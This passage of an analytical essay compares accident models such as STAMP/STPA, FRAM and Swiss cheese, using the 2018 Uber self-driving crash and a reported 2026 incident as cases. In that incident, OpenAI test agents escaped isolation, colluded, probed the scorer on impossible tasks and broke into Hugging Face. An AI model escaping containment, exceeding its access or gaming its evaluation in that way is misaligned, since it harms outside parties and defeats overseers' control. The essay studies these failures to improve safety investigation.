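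One of Leveson's examples shows why it helps to observe how work usually goes right. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before an operation. She had never given it before similar operations, and this had done no harm, but a new surgical procedure required it. Nobody had told her, the electronic record did not say who was responsible, and everyone thought someone else was giving the drug. The same thing happened three times before investigators examined the whole system. Leveson uses the case to argue for system design, and the hospital did need better communication, but the nurse was doing what had always worked. Leveson doubts that investigators should spend time on how things usually go right, because "we know that before the accident occurred", but the people who introduced the new procedure apparently did not know how the work was usually done.

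Leveson's objection to Hollnagel's claim that success and failure happen in the same way is stronger for machines than for people. A car's brakes stop the car by performing as designed, not by making approximate adjustments, and corrosion in a tank is not an adjustment either. She concludes that his model cannot explain accidents in general. Provan and Rae, who discussed Hollnagel's book over several episodes of their podcast, suggest taking theorists "seriously and not literally". Read that way, Hollnagel is claiming that habits that usually keep a system working can also contribute to its accidents. This applies to the doctor who skims ordinary drafts, but it does not help an engineer understand corrosion.

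### Is FRAM an analysis, and is it linear?

Leveson argues that FRAM only describes a system, much like the 1960s diagramming technique SADT, and does not include a way to analyse it. Someone could in theory work through every state the diagram allows, but the aircraft collision avoidance system her group specified had at least 10⁴⁰ states.

The coding-agent study partly answers her, because its analysts did get findings from their diagram by asking how normal variations might combine at each of its weak points. In STPA, too, a control structure reveals no hazards until an analyst asks the four questions about each control action. But STPA's questions are more specific, and an analyst can check whether all of them have been asked. FRAM gives less guidance on which combinations to examine or when to stop.

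Leveson also says FRAM is still linear. In her view, Hollnagel has only replaced component failures with growing variations, and the events still form a sequence. Her description fits the morning at the pharmacy, where late weighing, a batch of orders and a hurried check lead to a wrong dose. It fits the codebase pattern less well, because the agent's output becomes its own input and changes the standard by which people judge its next output. An analyst could write this loop out as a month-by-month sequence, but the same is true of any feedback loop in STAMP.

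### Design or adaptation

Leveson calls her approach Safety-III. It means systems engineering for safety, with STAMP as its accident model. She says most of it has existed for decades. *Safety III; more of a prequel than a sequel*, a commentary from the Danish patient-safety society Dansk Selskab for Patientsikkerhed, makes the same point, noting that her approach draws on methods from the Second World War. Leveson defines a resilient system as one that maintains its safety constraints even when something unplanned happens.

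Both schools learned from Rasmussen, think that blaming an operator explains very little, and look for accidents that can happen without a component failing. They disagree about where safety comes from. According to Surfing Complexity (2024), a software engineer's blog, Leveson thinks the design should make the system safe, so an accident always points to an error in the design. Many resilience engineers expect every design to meet situations that its designers did not foresee, and rely on people to handle them.

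Leveson replies that people can only do this if the design lets them. They need to know that a hazard exists, have accurate information about the system's state in time, and have an action available that will help. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement that the operators needed, and their skill could not make up for its loss. Leveson thinks Safety-II concentrates on front-line workers and neglects the equipment and organisation around them. This is a fair warning to managers who might praise their staff's resilience instead of paying for repairs. It is a less fair criticism of FRAM, which the study's analysts used to model policies, infrastructure and software as well as people.

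They also differ about how much freedom to leave. *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022), a critique of Safety-II, quotes a description of resilience engineering as working as close as possible to the boundaries of failure, and contrasts this with defence in depth. Safety-II does not have to mean working that close to failure, but its advocates need a way to tell useful adjustments from dangerous ones. Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, argues that both Hollnagel's and Leveson's approaches pay too little attention to risk, which people need to consider when choosing and applying an approach.

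In the hospital, Leveson would want the program that blocks doses based on old weights in place before the first patient received a drug. A resilience engineer would come back a month later to watch how doctors use it. If the ward's scales are at the other end of the corridor, some doctors may be bypassing the block by re-entering the old weight with today's date.

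## Two AI incidents explained by each model

An accident model matters in practice if it changes what investigators find or what companies fix. This section uses two incidents as a rough test, the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving test car in 2018 and a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. An investigator could describe either as a chain of events, as gaps in defences or as inadequate control. The explanations below are illustrations based on published facts, and neither set of official findings follows this scheme. As with the Grayrigg derailment, all three explanations draw on the same reports, so the comparison cannot show which model would have helped investigators uncover more.

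### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

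| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, changing several times | Switched between the two predictions above |
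| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Registered an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking towards the car's lane. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

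Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software did not alert her until the second was over. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not if it would merely soften the impact.

Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, which would have reduced the benefit of removing the delay alone. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that a car braking as hard as Uber's limits allowed, from 1.2 seconds before impact, would still have hit Herzberg at just over 30 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. Uber later raised the limit on the build-up fourfold, which by the same calculation would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

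The Volvo came with collision warning and emergency brakes, but Uber disabled them whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the car's brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The factory brakes avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

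The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent about a third of the drive looking down and looked up about one second before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

### Three explanations of the crash

In the simplest chain of events, the operator looked down at her phone, did not see Herzberg and did not brake. The NTSB's statement of probable cause also starts with the operator's distraction, before it turns to Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight. An investigator who stopped at the operator would probably recommend replacing her and enforcing the ban on phones. Uber had already tried similar measures. In the eleven months to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. But it seldom checked the recordings from its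 in-car cameras unless someone had reported a problem, so it had little idea how often operators used their phones.

An investigator using the Swiss cheese model would ask which defences were missing. Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking and rarely used its cameras to monitor operators. In autumn 2017, it had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. The second operator's main job had been to record unusual events, but a second person might also have seen Herzberg or discouraged the first from watching television. The NTSB similarly describes these decisions as removing layers of "safety redundancy".

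However, the software and the operator were not independent layers. People tend to stop watching a machine that usually works, which researchers call automation complacency. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. If Uber had improved the software slightly, she might have paid even less attention, like the doctors who skim a better assistant's drafts.

In a STAMP analysis, one safety constraint might be that a test car must not hit people whom its software fails to recognise. The software depended on the operator to handle emergencies, but she was relying on it to drive. Neither she nor her supervisors had the feedback they needed. According to the simulation, Volvo's system would have warned her 2.5 seconds before the impact, but Uber's alerted her only 0.2 seconds before. Her supervisors could have learned about the phone from the camera recordings, but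 there is no evidence that they ever reviewed them.

The same questions apply to the company and its regulators. Engineers had disabled one automatic braking system and delayed the other, relying on an alert operator in both cases. Uber then removed the second operator. Someone needed to consider these decisions together, but the company had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing self-driving cars, and federal safety reports were voluntary.

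| Explanation | Remedies it suggests most directly |
|---|---|
| Chain of events | Replace the operator and enforce the phone ban; correct how the software classifies and tracks people |
| Gaps in defences | Switch Volvo's brakes back on; restore the second operator; monitor the operator's attention |
| Inadequate control | Warn the operator earlier; make someone independent of the test programme assess changes that rely on her; require the state's approval before testing |

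Uber took measures from all three rows. It corrected the software, removed the one-second delay, restored the second operator and found a way to keep Volvo's automatic braking on. It added a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also set up a safety department separate from the teams that develop and test the cars.

The NTSB's statement of cause starts with the operator, but none of its six recommendations is about her. Two are for the federal regulator, two for Arizona, one for an association of state vehicle agencies and one for Uber. A STAMP analyst would have little to add. The most likely addition is a recommendation about the missing alert at the start of the one-second delay, which the NTSB reports but does not include in its findings. An alert then would probably have come too late to save Herzberg, but it might help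 in a slower emergency.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI ran many copies of them as agents in an isolated environment and switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

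OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. On the same day, two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

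Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, but as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

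OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the attack, and its account gives the following dates:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and using the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security alert led responders to the same kind of activity in this test. The staff on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
- **5 July:** After heavy use by agents had brought down an internal service, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and closed the routes they knew about.
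- **7 July:** The tests resumed.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.
- **19 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to the tests, and staff began to stop them.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved and told Hugging Face.

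Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. This is fair, but different employees had different pieces of information. Responders had known since 27 June that the agents were communicating. OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance.

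### Why it took days

Hugging Face could not tell OpenAI whose agents were responsible because it did not know. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had identified the attacker only as an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim. In STAMP's terms, OpenAI's process model did not include the possibility that the attack had come from its own tests. This is surprising after the events of 5 July, but the responders had closed the routes they had found and may have thought the problem was over.

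OpenAI discovered the connection partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned what agents were doing inside OpenAI's own systems six days after the attack. While investigating the alert, responders found passwords and other credentials belonging to Hugging Face. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover the connection.

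### Three explanations of the intrusion

In a chain-of-events model, the incident began with impossible tasks, followed by a search for ways to cheat, an escape from the test environment, the discovery of exposed passwords and the break-in. An engineer can break the chain by fixing the weaknesses that the agents used. OpenAI did this on 5 and 6 July, but agents were back on the internet by another route on 8 July. This supports Rasmussen's view that when one trigger is removed, another will probably replace it.

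The Swiss cheese model fits too. OpenAI had deliberately removed some of the layers, including the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. Its preliminary experiments suggest that these safeguards can make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. Two other layers, the separation between agents and the barrier to the internet, depended on the same internal service, so a problem with that service could defeat both. OpenAI now wants several independent controls for each security objective, which is close to Dung and Mai's advice to combine safeguards with different weaknesses.

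A STAMP analyst would probably start with the constraint that agents under test must not affect systems outside the test, and ask who was responsible for enforcing it. The staff on call advised against stopping the test in June, but OpenAI's report does not say who approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI has since promised to define which teams respond to incidents like this, and who can pause a test, notify outsiders or approve a restart. This suggests that these responsibilities were unclear before.

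The analyst would also look for missing feedback. OpenAI had been monitoring its models' written reasoning mainly when employees used them for coding, not during research tests. Another feedback problem began in training. Models sometimes earned rewards for getting around the limits of their environment, and OpenAI found that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Some of the agents' training also took place while the earlier message board and internet access were available. The weaknesses in OpenAI's environment may therefore have helped shape the model that later exploited it. An investigator could add this to a chain of events, but no alarm or outage would have drawn attention to it.

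| Explanation | Remedies it suggests most directly |
|---|---|
| Chain of events | Close the weaknesses the agents used; remove impossible tasks; replace the exposed passwords |
| Gaps in defences | Add independent limits on network access; keep more safeguards on during tests |
| Inadequate control | Decide who can stop a test and approve its restart; make sure evidence of evasion reaches them; stop rewarding evasion in training |

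The test was meant to measure what the models could do without safeguards, so keeping more of them on would make it safer but less informative. OpenAI instead plans mainly to strengthen isolation, and also to improve monitoring, change training and clarify responsibilities.

The most useful change may be that OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the staff on call let the test continue even though they knew that agents were using an internal service in ways nobody had intended. The new rule makes stopping the default, but its value depends on whether people follow it when an important test is behind schedule.

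### Does the model make the difference?

Both official reports are built around detailed timelines, and both go well beyond the last mistake before the harm. The NTSB traced the crash to the operator's phone use and also to Arizona's weak oversight of automated vehicle testing. OpenAI traced its incident to its training methods and its rules for responding to incidents. A careful event-based investigation can therefore reach most of the findings that STAMP's questions would prompt, as the Dutch investigation of Moerdijk did.

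The choice of model may matter more in the first few hours or days, when someone has to decide how far to investigate before work can resume. On 5 July OpenAI's responders repaired a compromised service. STAMP might have led them to ask why the agents kept trying to get out and who else needed to know. But a responder with a simple list of causes could have asked the same questions, and might have had just as little time to pursue them.

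An investigator's mandate can also affect the findings more than the accident model does. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days and received over a thousand transcripts of the agents' work. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were outside their scope, so no accident model would have let them establish who should have stopped the tests. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the researchers report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. Most of what is known about the company's decisions therefore comes from the company. At Tempe, by contrast, a federal agency decided what to investigate and published criticism of Uber and two governments.

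METR has called for broader independent investigations. According to The Decoder, METR thinks these should establish whether training reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR calls this part of the work "root cause" analysis, a term Leveson dislikes, but to answer these questions an investigator would have to look well beyond the first convenient explanation.

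### The danger of hindsight

Knowing how an incident ended makes the warnings before it look clearer than they were. OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Judging the 27 June decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts the staff had received and how many had turned out to be harmless. Uber's managers could also have found their record reassuring. In the 18 months before the crash, their cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, but in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the Uber.

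One safeguard is to judge people by what they or others in their position already knew. Uber trained its operators to look out for people crossing away from crosswalks, so it could have known before the crash that its software should expect them. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two operators in each car. By 5 July OpenAI knew that a test had led to the takeover of an internal service. It needed to ask how much danger remained, even without knowing about Hugging Face, though it might still have reached the wrong answer.

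Hindsight also makes remedies look more effective. Uber simulated the crash with its newer software and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Both claims may be true, but each concerns an incident the company already understood, so it is weak evidence of how the remedy would perform in the next one.

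A warning from before the event is more convincing. In June 2026, a month before the intrusion, the analysts who studied coding agents reported that no one had been named to pause or restrict a model. They were examining a different use of agents and did not predict an attack, but they had raised the question of who could stop the agents, which OpenAI later had to answer.

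## Does STPA find hazards that other methods miss?

To compare two hazard analysis methods fairly, researchers would give the same design to separate teams of equal skill, then run the system for years to see what went wrong and which team had foreseen it. This is slow and expensive, so most comparisons rework an analysis someone else has already finished. Leveson wrote in 2026 that there had been very few scientific comparisons between STPA and HAZOP, a method common in the chemical industry, and that these often matched experienced HAZOP teams against STPA beginners on very simple systems. One study avoids these problems, and she considers it the most useful.

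### The fertiliser plant

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to quantities such as flow and pressure in each part of a plant. The team then brainstorms the causes and consequences of each resulting deviation, as the consultancy Primatech explains. "No flow" in a cooling pipe might lead the team to a blocked valve. Because the team looks for deviations as well as failures, comparing STPA with HAZOP is a harder test of STPA than comparing it with a search for broken parts.

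Leveson describes a 2022 study in which Kamran Jamal and colleagues compared STPA with HAZOP on the carbon dioxide removal system of a real fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, a multidisciplinary HAZOP team led by facilitators with decades of experience had examined the design, and independent reviewers had checked the results for gaps. The team produced 436 actions, most of them about matters such as alarms, interlocks, control actions and procedures.

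The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because its design lacked a requirement to cut off the seal gas supply whenever the methanator, one of the plant's reactors, shut down automatically. The HAZOP team had not identified this requirement.

A second team then applied STPA to the same system. It included experts with more than ten years' experience of the method but knew less about the plant than the HAZOP team did. Nobody told its members about the fire, and they could use only information available before the plant opened.

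Both teams found physical problems such as blocked or failed valves. According to Leveson, the HAZOP team did not adequately consider several other kinds of problem:

- missing or unsafe logic in the automatic controllers
- feedback that operators or software needed but did not get
- operators' mistaken assumptions about what the automation would do
- an automatic shutdown that works in almost every case except one
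- conflicting commands, for example when a person opens a valve just as an automatic system shuts down the equipment downstream
- common causes that defeat backup systems.

Only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrective actions that followed it.

### What one fire can prove

The STPA analysts did not know the outcome, which makes this study much stronger than the analyses of Moerdijk or Grayrigg. But whoever chose the plant presumably did know. The comparison starts from a fire that the HAZOP team had failed to foresee, so the STPA team could not have done worse on this point.

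Suppose a plant has 100 serious flaws, and STPA and HAZOP each independently find 80 of them. Each method will then find 16 of the 20 flaws that the other missed. A researcher who studies only accidents that HAZOP missed will therefore see STPA succeed four times out of five, even though the two methods are equally good. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by choosing plants before anyone knew which would have accidents, or by also including accidents that happened after an STPA.

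Leveson does not give a total for the STPA team's findings or say whether the HAZOP team found anything important that the STPA team missed. This seems possible, since the HAZOP team knew the equipment better. A total would not settle much, because the HAZOP team produced 436 actions and still missed the requirement that mattered in the fire. An STPA team could also write hundreds of unsafe control actions and miss the requirement that matters in the next accident.

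John Thomas, who wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson, appears to be a co-author of the study. His involvement probably helped the team use STPA properly, but a repeat by people with no stake in the method would be more convincing. For now, the study is good evidence that experienced STPA analysts can find an important flaw that a competent HAZOP team has missed, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

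### Reworking someone else's example

In her 2004 report on STPA, Leveson compared an STPA analysis of TCAS II, an aircraft collision avoidance system, with a fault tree for the same system. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had drawn the fault tree for the Federal Aviation Administration. Leveson called the tree first-rate but concluded that the STPA analysis was "more comprehensive and complete".

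This is weaker evidence than the fertiliser study, because Leveson was judging her own method and chose the system partly because the tree already existed. The STPA analysts also had an executable model of the equipment and its users. Some of their advantage may have come from the model rather than from STPA's questions, just as the fault trees for Ladkin's pressure tank improved after someone modelled the control loops.

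Leveson has also published results unfavourable to her own ideas. In the 1990s she proposed adding two levels above a chain of events, one for the conditions that allowed the events and one for the organisational weaknesses behind those conditions. She tried this on eight aerospace accidents and concluded that it improved on a simple chain but gave little help in choosing which causes to include. Her judgement of the TCAS II comparison still needs an independent check.

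Other researchers have applied STPA to the worked example in ARP 4761, a guide to safety assessment for aircraft. Ladkin accepts that redoing a worked example is a standard way to compare methods, but he is wary of generalising from this one. He notes that people often respond to such papers by saying that any doctoral student can improve a technique until it does better on one chosen example. He replies that if so many papers show the traditional methods missing hazards, those methods very probably do miss them.

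He supported this with real cases. In 2008, near Learmonth, Australia, an Airbus A330 pitched without any command from its pilots, injuring people on board. A faulty unit had produced misleading signals, which the flight control software accepted as true. Ladkin says the usual techniques had not identified this danger.

His argument shows that the older methods need improvement, but it does not show that STPA misses fewer hazards, because people can rework an STPA analysis too. Daniel Jackson improved on one of Leveson's analyses using Alloy, a language for describing designs so that a computer can search them for flaws. Jan Sanders of Ladkin's group then improved on Jackson's analysis using a third method, ontological hazard analysis. Each had an earlier analysis to start from, which may explain part of their success.

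Ladkin also doubts that any method can explain some kinds of human behaviour in advance. In airliner crashes at Amsterdam in 2009 and San Francisco in 2013, experienced crews did not monitor the basics of their final approach until it was too late. He put the chance that some method would explain this behaviour at "just about zero". An STPA team could list "the crew does not notice that the aircraft is too slow" as a danger, but it would be harder to find out why trained pilots would stop checking.

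### How many hazards are there?

Nobody can calculate what share of the hazards a method finds, because nobody knows how many there are. Ladkin's complaint that fault trees lack a reliable check for completeness also applies partly to STPA, since a reviewer can confirm that the analysts asked every question but not that the control structure includes every controller and action.

Two separate teams could make a rough estimate of the total, using a technique that biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose that both teams analyse the hospital's drug-order assistant. One finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The first team has found two thirds of the second team's hazards. If it has also found two thirds of all the hazards, then

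total ≈ (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

The two lists together contain 50 different hazards, so about ten are still missing. The real number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes the teams' chances of finding a hazard are independent, but some hazards are hard for everyone to see. Rismani and colleagues have suggested that analysts work separately and then compare their lists, which would provide the figures for this calculation.

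The calculation also assumes that the teams describe hazards in similar ways, and they may not. *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* reports that people found it very difficult to learn to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop, and that choosing the right level of detail was a major challenge. One analyst might draw "the pharmacy" as a single controller, while another draws the pharmacist, the pharmacy's computer and the person who delivers the drugs. They would then ask the four questions about different control actions.

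A rough drawing of the control structure can still be useful. When Google's trainers introduced STPA to new teams, they often found missing or inadequate feedback, because developers had spent less time on feedback than on commands. Finding these gaps does not require a complete list of hazards, and a team could fix them before going any further.

### What an analysis costs

Leveson reports that the STPA team at the fertiliser plant was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time. If "time" means the length of the project, the STPA took less than a quarter of the labour. She says comparisons in other industries have also found STPA cheaper than standard techniques, particularly once people have experience with it, but that researchers still need to compare its cost with HAZOP's. In the Grayrigg comparison, however, the STAMP analysis took about twice as long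 as the others, although that was an investigation of a past accident.

Google has tried STPA on software that runs its own services. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), written by two Google engineers and published by the computing association USENIX, explains why. The company's reliability engineers had spent about fifteen years trying to make systems behave as their designers intended, and they now also wanted to ask whether the intended design was right. Learning from past failures was not enough, because the engineers worked hard to prevent the failures they would have learned from.

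In a pilot study at Google, two engineers used STPA part-time for five months. *STPA & AI Control* (Mylius, 2025) reports that Google thought their findings could have prevented serious incidents. This is encouraging for such a small team, but it is Google's own judgement of what would have happened and is subject to hindsight bias.

Google's later claims have the opposite problem. In a 2025 presentation at SREcon, a conference for reliability engineers, Google said it first used STPA in 2020 and had since found and fixed problems, including in Google Maps, before they caused incidents. If an engineer fixes a flaw in time, nobody can see what incident it would have caused or whether an ordinary review would have found the flaw.

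The same presentation describes STPA's output as a comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) makes a more modest claim about a shorter analysis of a programme that curated training materials on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, for a total of about 50 hours of work, and considered the results accurate but "not exhaustive". That is a reasonable amount of time for a first look at an organisation, though a training programme is much simpler than the AI systems it teaches people to use.

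### Language models as analysts

Because the lists of unsafe control actions and loss scenarios grow so quickly, researchers have asked language models to write them.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* describes one such test. The researchers gave GPT-4o the *STPA Handbook*'s control structure for an airliner's wheel brakes, along with lists of losses and hazards. The model wrote 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios, and people familiar with STPA rated them.

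| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 (78%) | 6 (12%) | 5 (10%) |
| Loss scenarios | 49 (98%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |

Two earlier studies of older models found that about half of the output or less was correct. The improvement may be real, but the 98 per cent figure is hard to accept. The list of hazards included some from other systems in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 loss scenarios concerned these. One such scenario was a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The raters marked all 22 as correct and useful, although the diagram showed an aircraft's brakes. Without those 22, only 27 of the 50 scenarios, or 54 per cent, count as correct and useful.

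The scenarios themselves are also disappointing. The first five blame an autopilot malfunction, a broken wing, an error in the taxiing system, a failed proximity system and a satellite communication error. Engineers developed STPA largely to get beyond such lists of component failures. The researchers acknowledge that their test was small, that the raters may have made mistakes, and that GPT-4o may have seen the handbook in training.

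These ratings measure whether the model's output is correct but not what it omits, and in a hazard analysis an omission is usually more dangerous than a useless entry. The researchers came closer to measuring omissions when they asked the model which hazards could lead to which losses in the handbook's examples. It found every link the handbook gives and at least one that Leveson and Thomas had left out, between exposing someone other than the patient to radiation and physically injuring that person. Even experts' published examples can have gaps, and a language model can be a way to check for them with little effort.

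### Analysing the analyst

An STPA tool built on a language model can itself contribute to accidents, for instance if engineers trust a nonexistent safety standard in its output. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues built such a tool and then applied STPA to it (*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, July 2026).

In their tool, the language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. An ordinary program then creates four blanks for each control action, one for each way the action could be unsafe. The model must fill in each blank or explain why it does not apply, so the tool does not rely on the model to generate every question.

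This keeps the model from silently skipping a question, but it can still overlook a control action. Tetteh and colleagues ran five language models on three conventional systems: automatic emergency braking, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. Given the same instructions, the models listed an average of between 45 (GPT-4o) and 183 (Claude Sonnet 4) unsafe control actions per system. Since the program creates four blanks for every action, much of the difference probably comes from how finely each model divided the control structure, a choice that Google's trainees also had trouble with. The longer lists may be more thorough, or they may divide the same dangers more finely.

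Individual blanks can also be wrong. In eight cases, one model's answer was incomplete, and the tool recorded the entry as not applicable. The tool logs this, but an engineer who looks only at the finished table could mistake a technical fault for a judgement that the action is safe.

When Tetteh and colleagues analysed their tool, they identified hazards such as these:

- nobody records what the tool asked the language model
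- the model's version changes between two analyses that an engineer wants to compare
- someone emails a report that still contains known errors
- a tampered description of the system steers the analysis.

They used these hazards to derive eight rules for managing the tool and another 21 for how it should write its analyses. They then had language models analyse the tool and counted how many of the rules the results reflected.

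| Models | Rules for managing the tool | Rules for writing analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 8 | 18 of 21 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 3 of 8 | 12 of 21 |

The stronger pair did much better, but the models' instructions already contained all 29 rules, so it did not discover them independently. Still, neither pair was simply repeating its instructions. The weaker pair reflected none of the eight management rules when it analysed conventional hardware with the same instructions. When it analysed the tool with no rules, it reflected an average of 4.7 of the eight over three runs, compared with 3 when it had the full set.

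The counting was crude because a program simply searched the text for particular words. Its results agreed only moderately with a language model's judgments of the same analyses, and no human safety experts scored them. Tetteh and colleagues therefore trust their comparisons between models more than the absolute figures, and say that a qualified reviewer must still check every analysis.

They also tested the tool with 20 requests designed to provoke errors, such as inventing a citation or leaving out one of the four types of unsafe control action. Only 10 per cent of the responses were fully safe without any rules, compared with 80 per cent with the 21 writing rules. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. Specific rules are clearly worth including, but they did not prevent every error.

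### Has anyone run a comparison on an AI system?

Tetteh and colleagues used only STPA, and they leave open whether their results would hold for fault trees or HAZOP. Rismani and colleagues and Hong and colleagues also applied STPA to AI systems, but neither group had a second team analyze the same systems with another method. The analysts who studied the coding agent came closer to a comparison by using both STPA and FRAM, but the same people did both analyses, and they had no incident record that could show which hazards were real.

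*Systems Thinking Applied to Automation and Workplace Safety* (Peper, 2017), an MIT thesis, compares hazard analysis methods on workplace automation, and *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) compares STPA with HAZOP. These automated systems are closer to AI than a fertiliser plant is, but their control actions are much easier to list than a language model's, so the results may not carry over.

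A fair test on AI might be quicker than one on a chemical plant, because AI companies often deploy new versions of their agents and keep detailed records of what the agents do. A company could give the same description of a planned deployment to an STPA team, a HAZOP team and a few experienced engineers with no set method, and seal their lists of hazards before the agents started work. After six months, someone outside the three teams could check each list against the incidents and near misses. The company would have to do this for many deployments, including the uneventful ones, and publish the results even if the engineers with no set method did best.

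## Should STPA findings be given probabilities?

An STPA can produce more findings than engineers have time to deal with. *Utilization of risk priority number to systems-theoretic process analysis* (Kim, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2020) lists 130 unsafe control actions and 976 loss scenarios for one system that compresses gas on the seabed. In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers would start with whatever contributes most to the total risk. Leveson objects that nobody knows the probabilities this would require, and that invented ones would draw attention to the wrong hazards. Nuclear engineers have nevertheless begun to put STPA findings into fault trees, and other researchers rank the findings without calculating a probability for each.

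### Leveson's objections to likelihood

Leveson measures risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, so her method does not need a probability. She also thinks engineers cannot estimate one for most of the causes that STPA finds. They can estimate a valve's failure rate from records of similar valves wearing out, but they have no records of how often a particular mistake in the requirements has been made. Old data are also a poor guide to a new system, because people usually build one to get something different. Even if the design stays the same, people change how they use it.

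*Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (Leveson, 2019) applies these objections to the risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. In the US military's standard version, a catastrophic event is a high risk if it is "occasional" but a medium risk if it is "improbable". Misjudging likelihood can therefore make a catastrophe look much less urgent.

Her group compared the official risk assessment for an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter with its own STPA. The official assessors had rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, because the aircraft had duplicate hardware and its software developers followed a rigorous process. Neither precaution protects against wrong requirements. The assessors also rated failures one at a time and assumed that the crew would respond correctly. In poor visibility, a crew might cope if it lost either the altitude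 reading or the heading, but not if it lost both. The STPA team found realistic ways that every failure rated improbable could happen.

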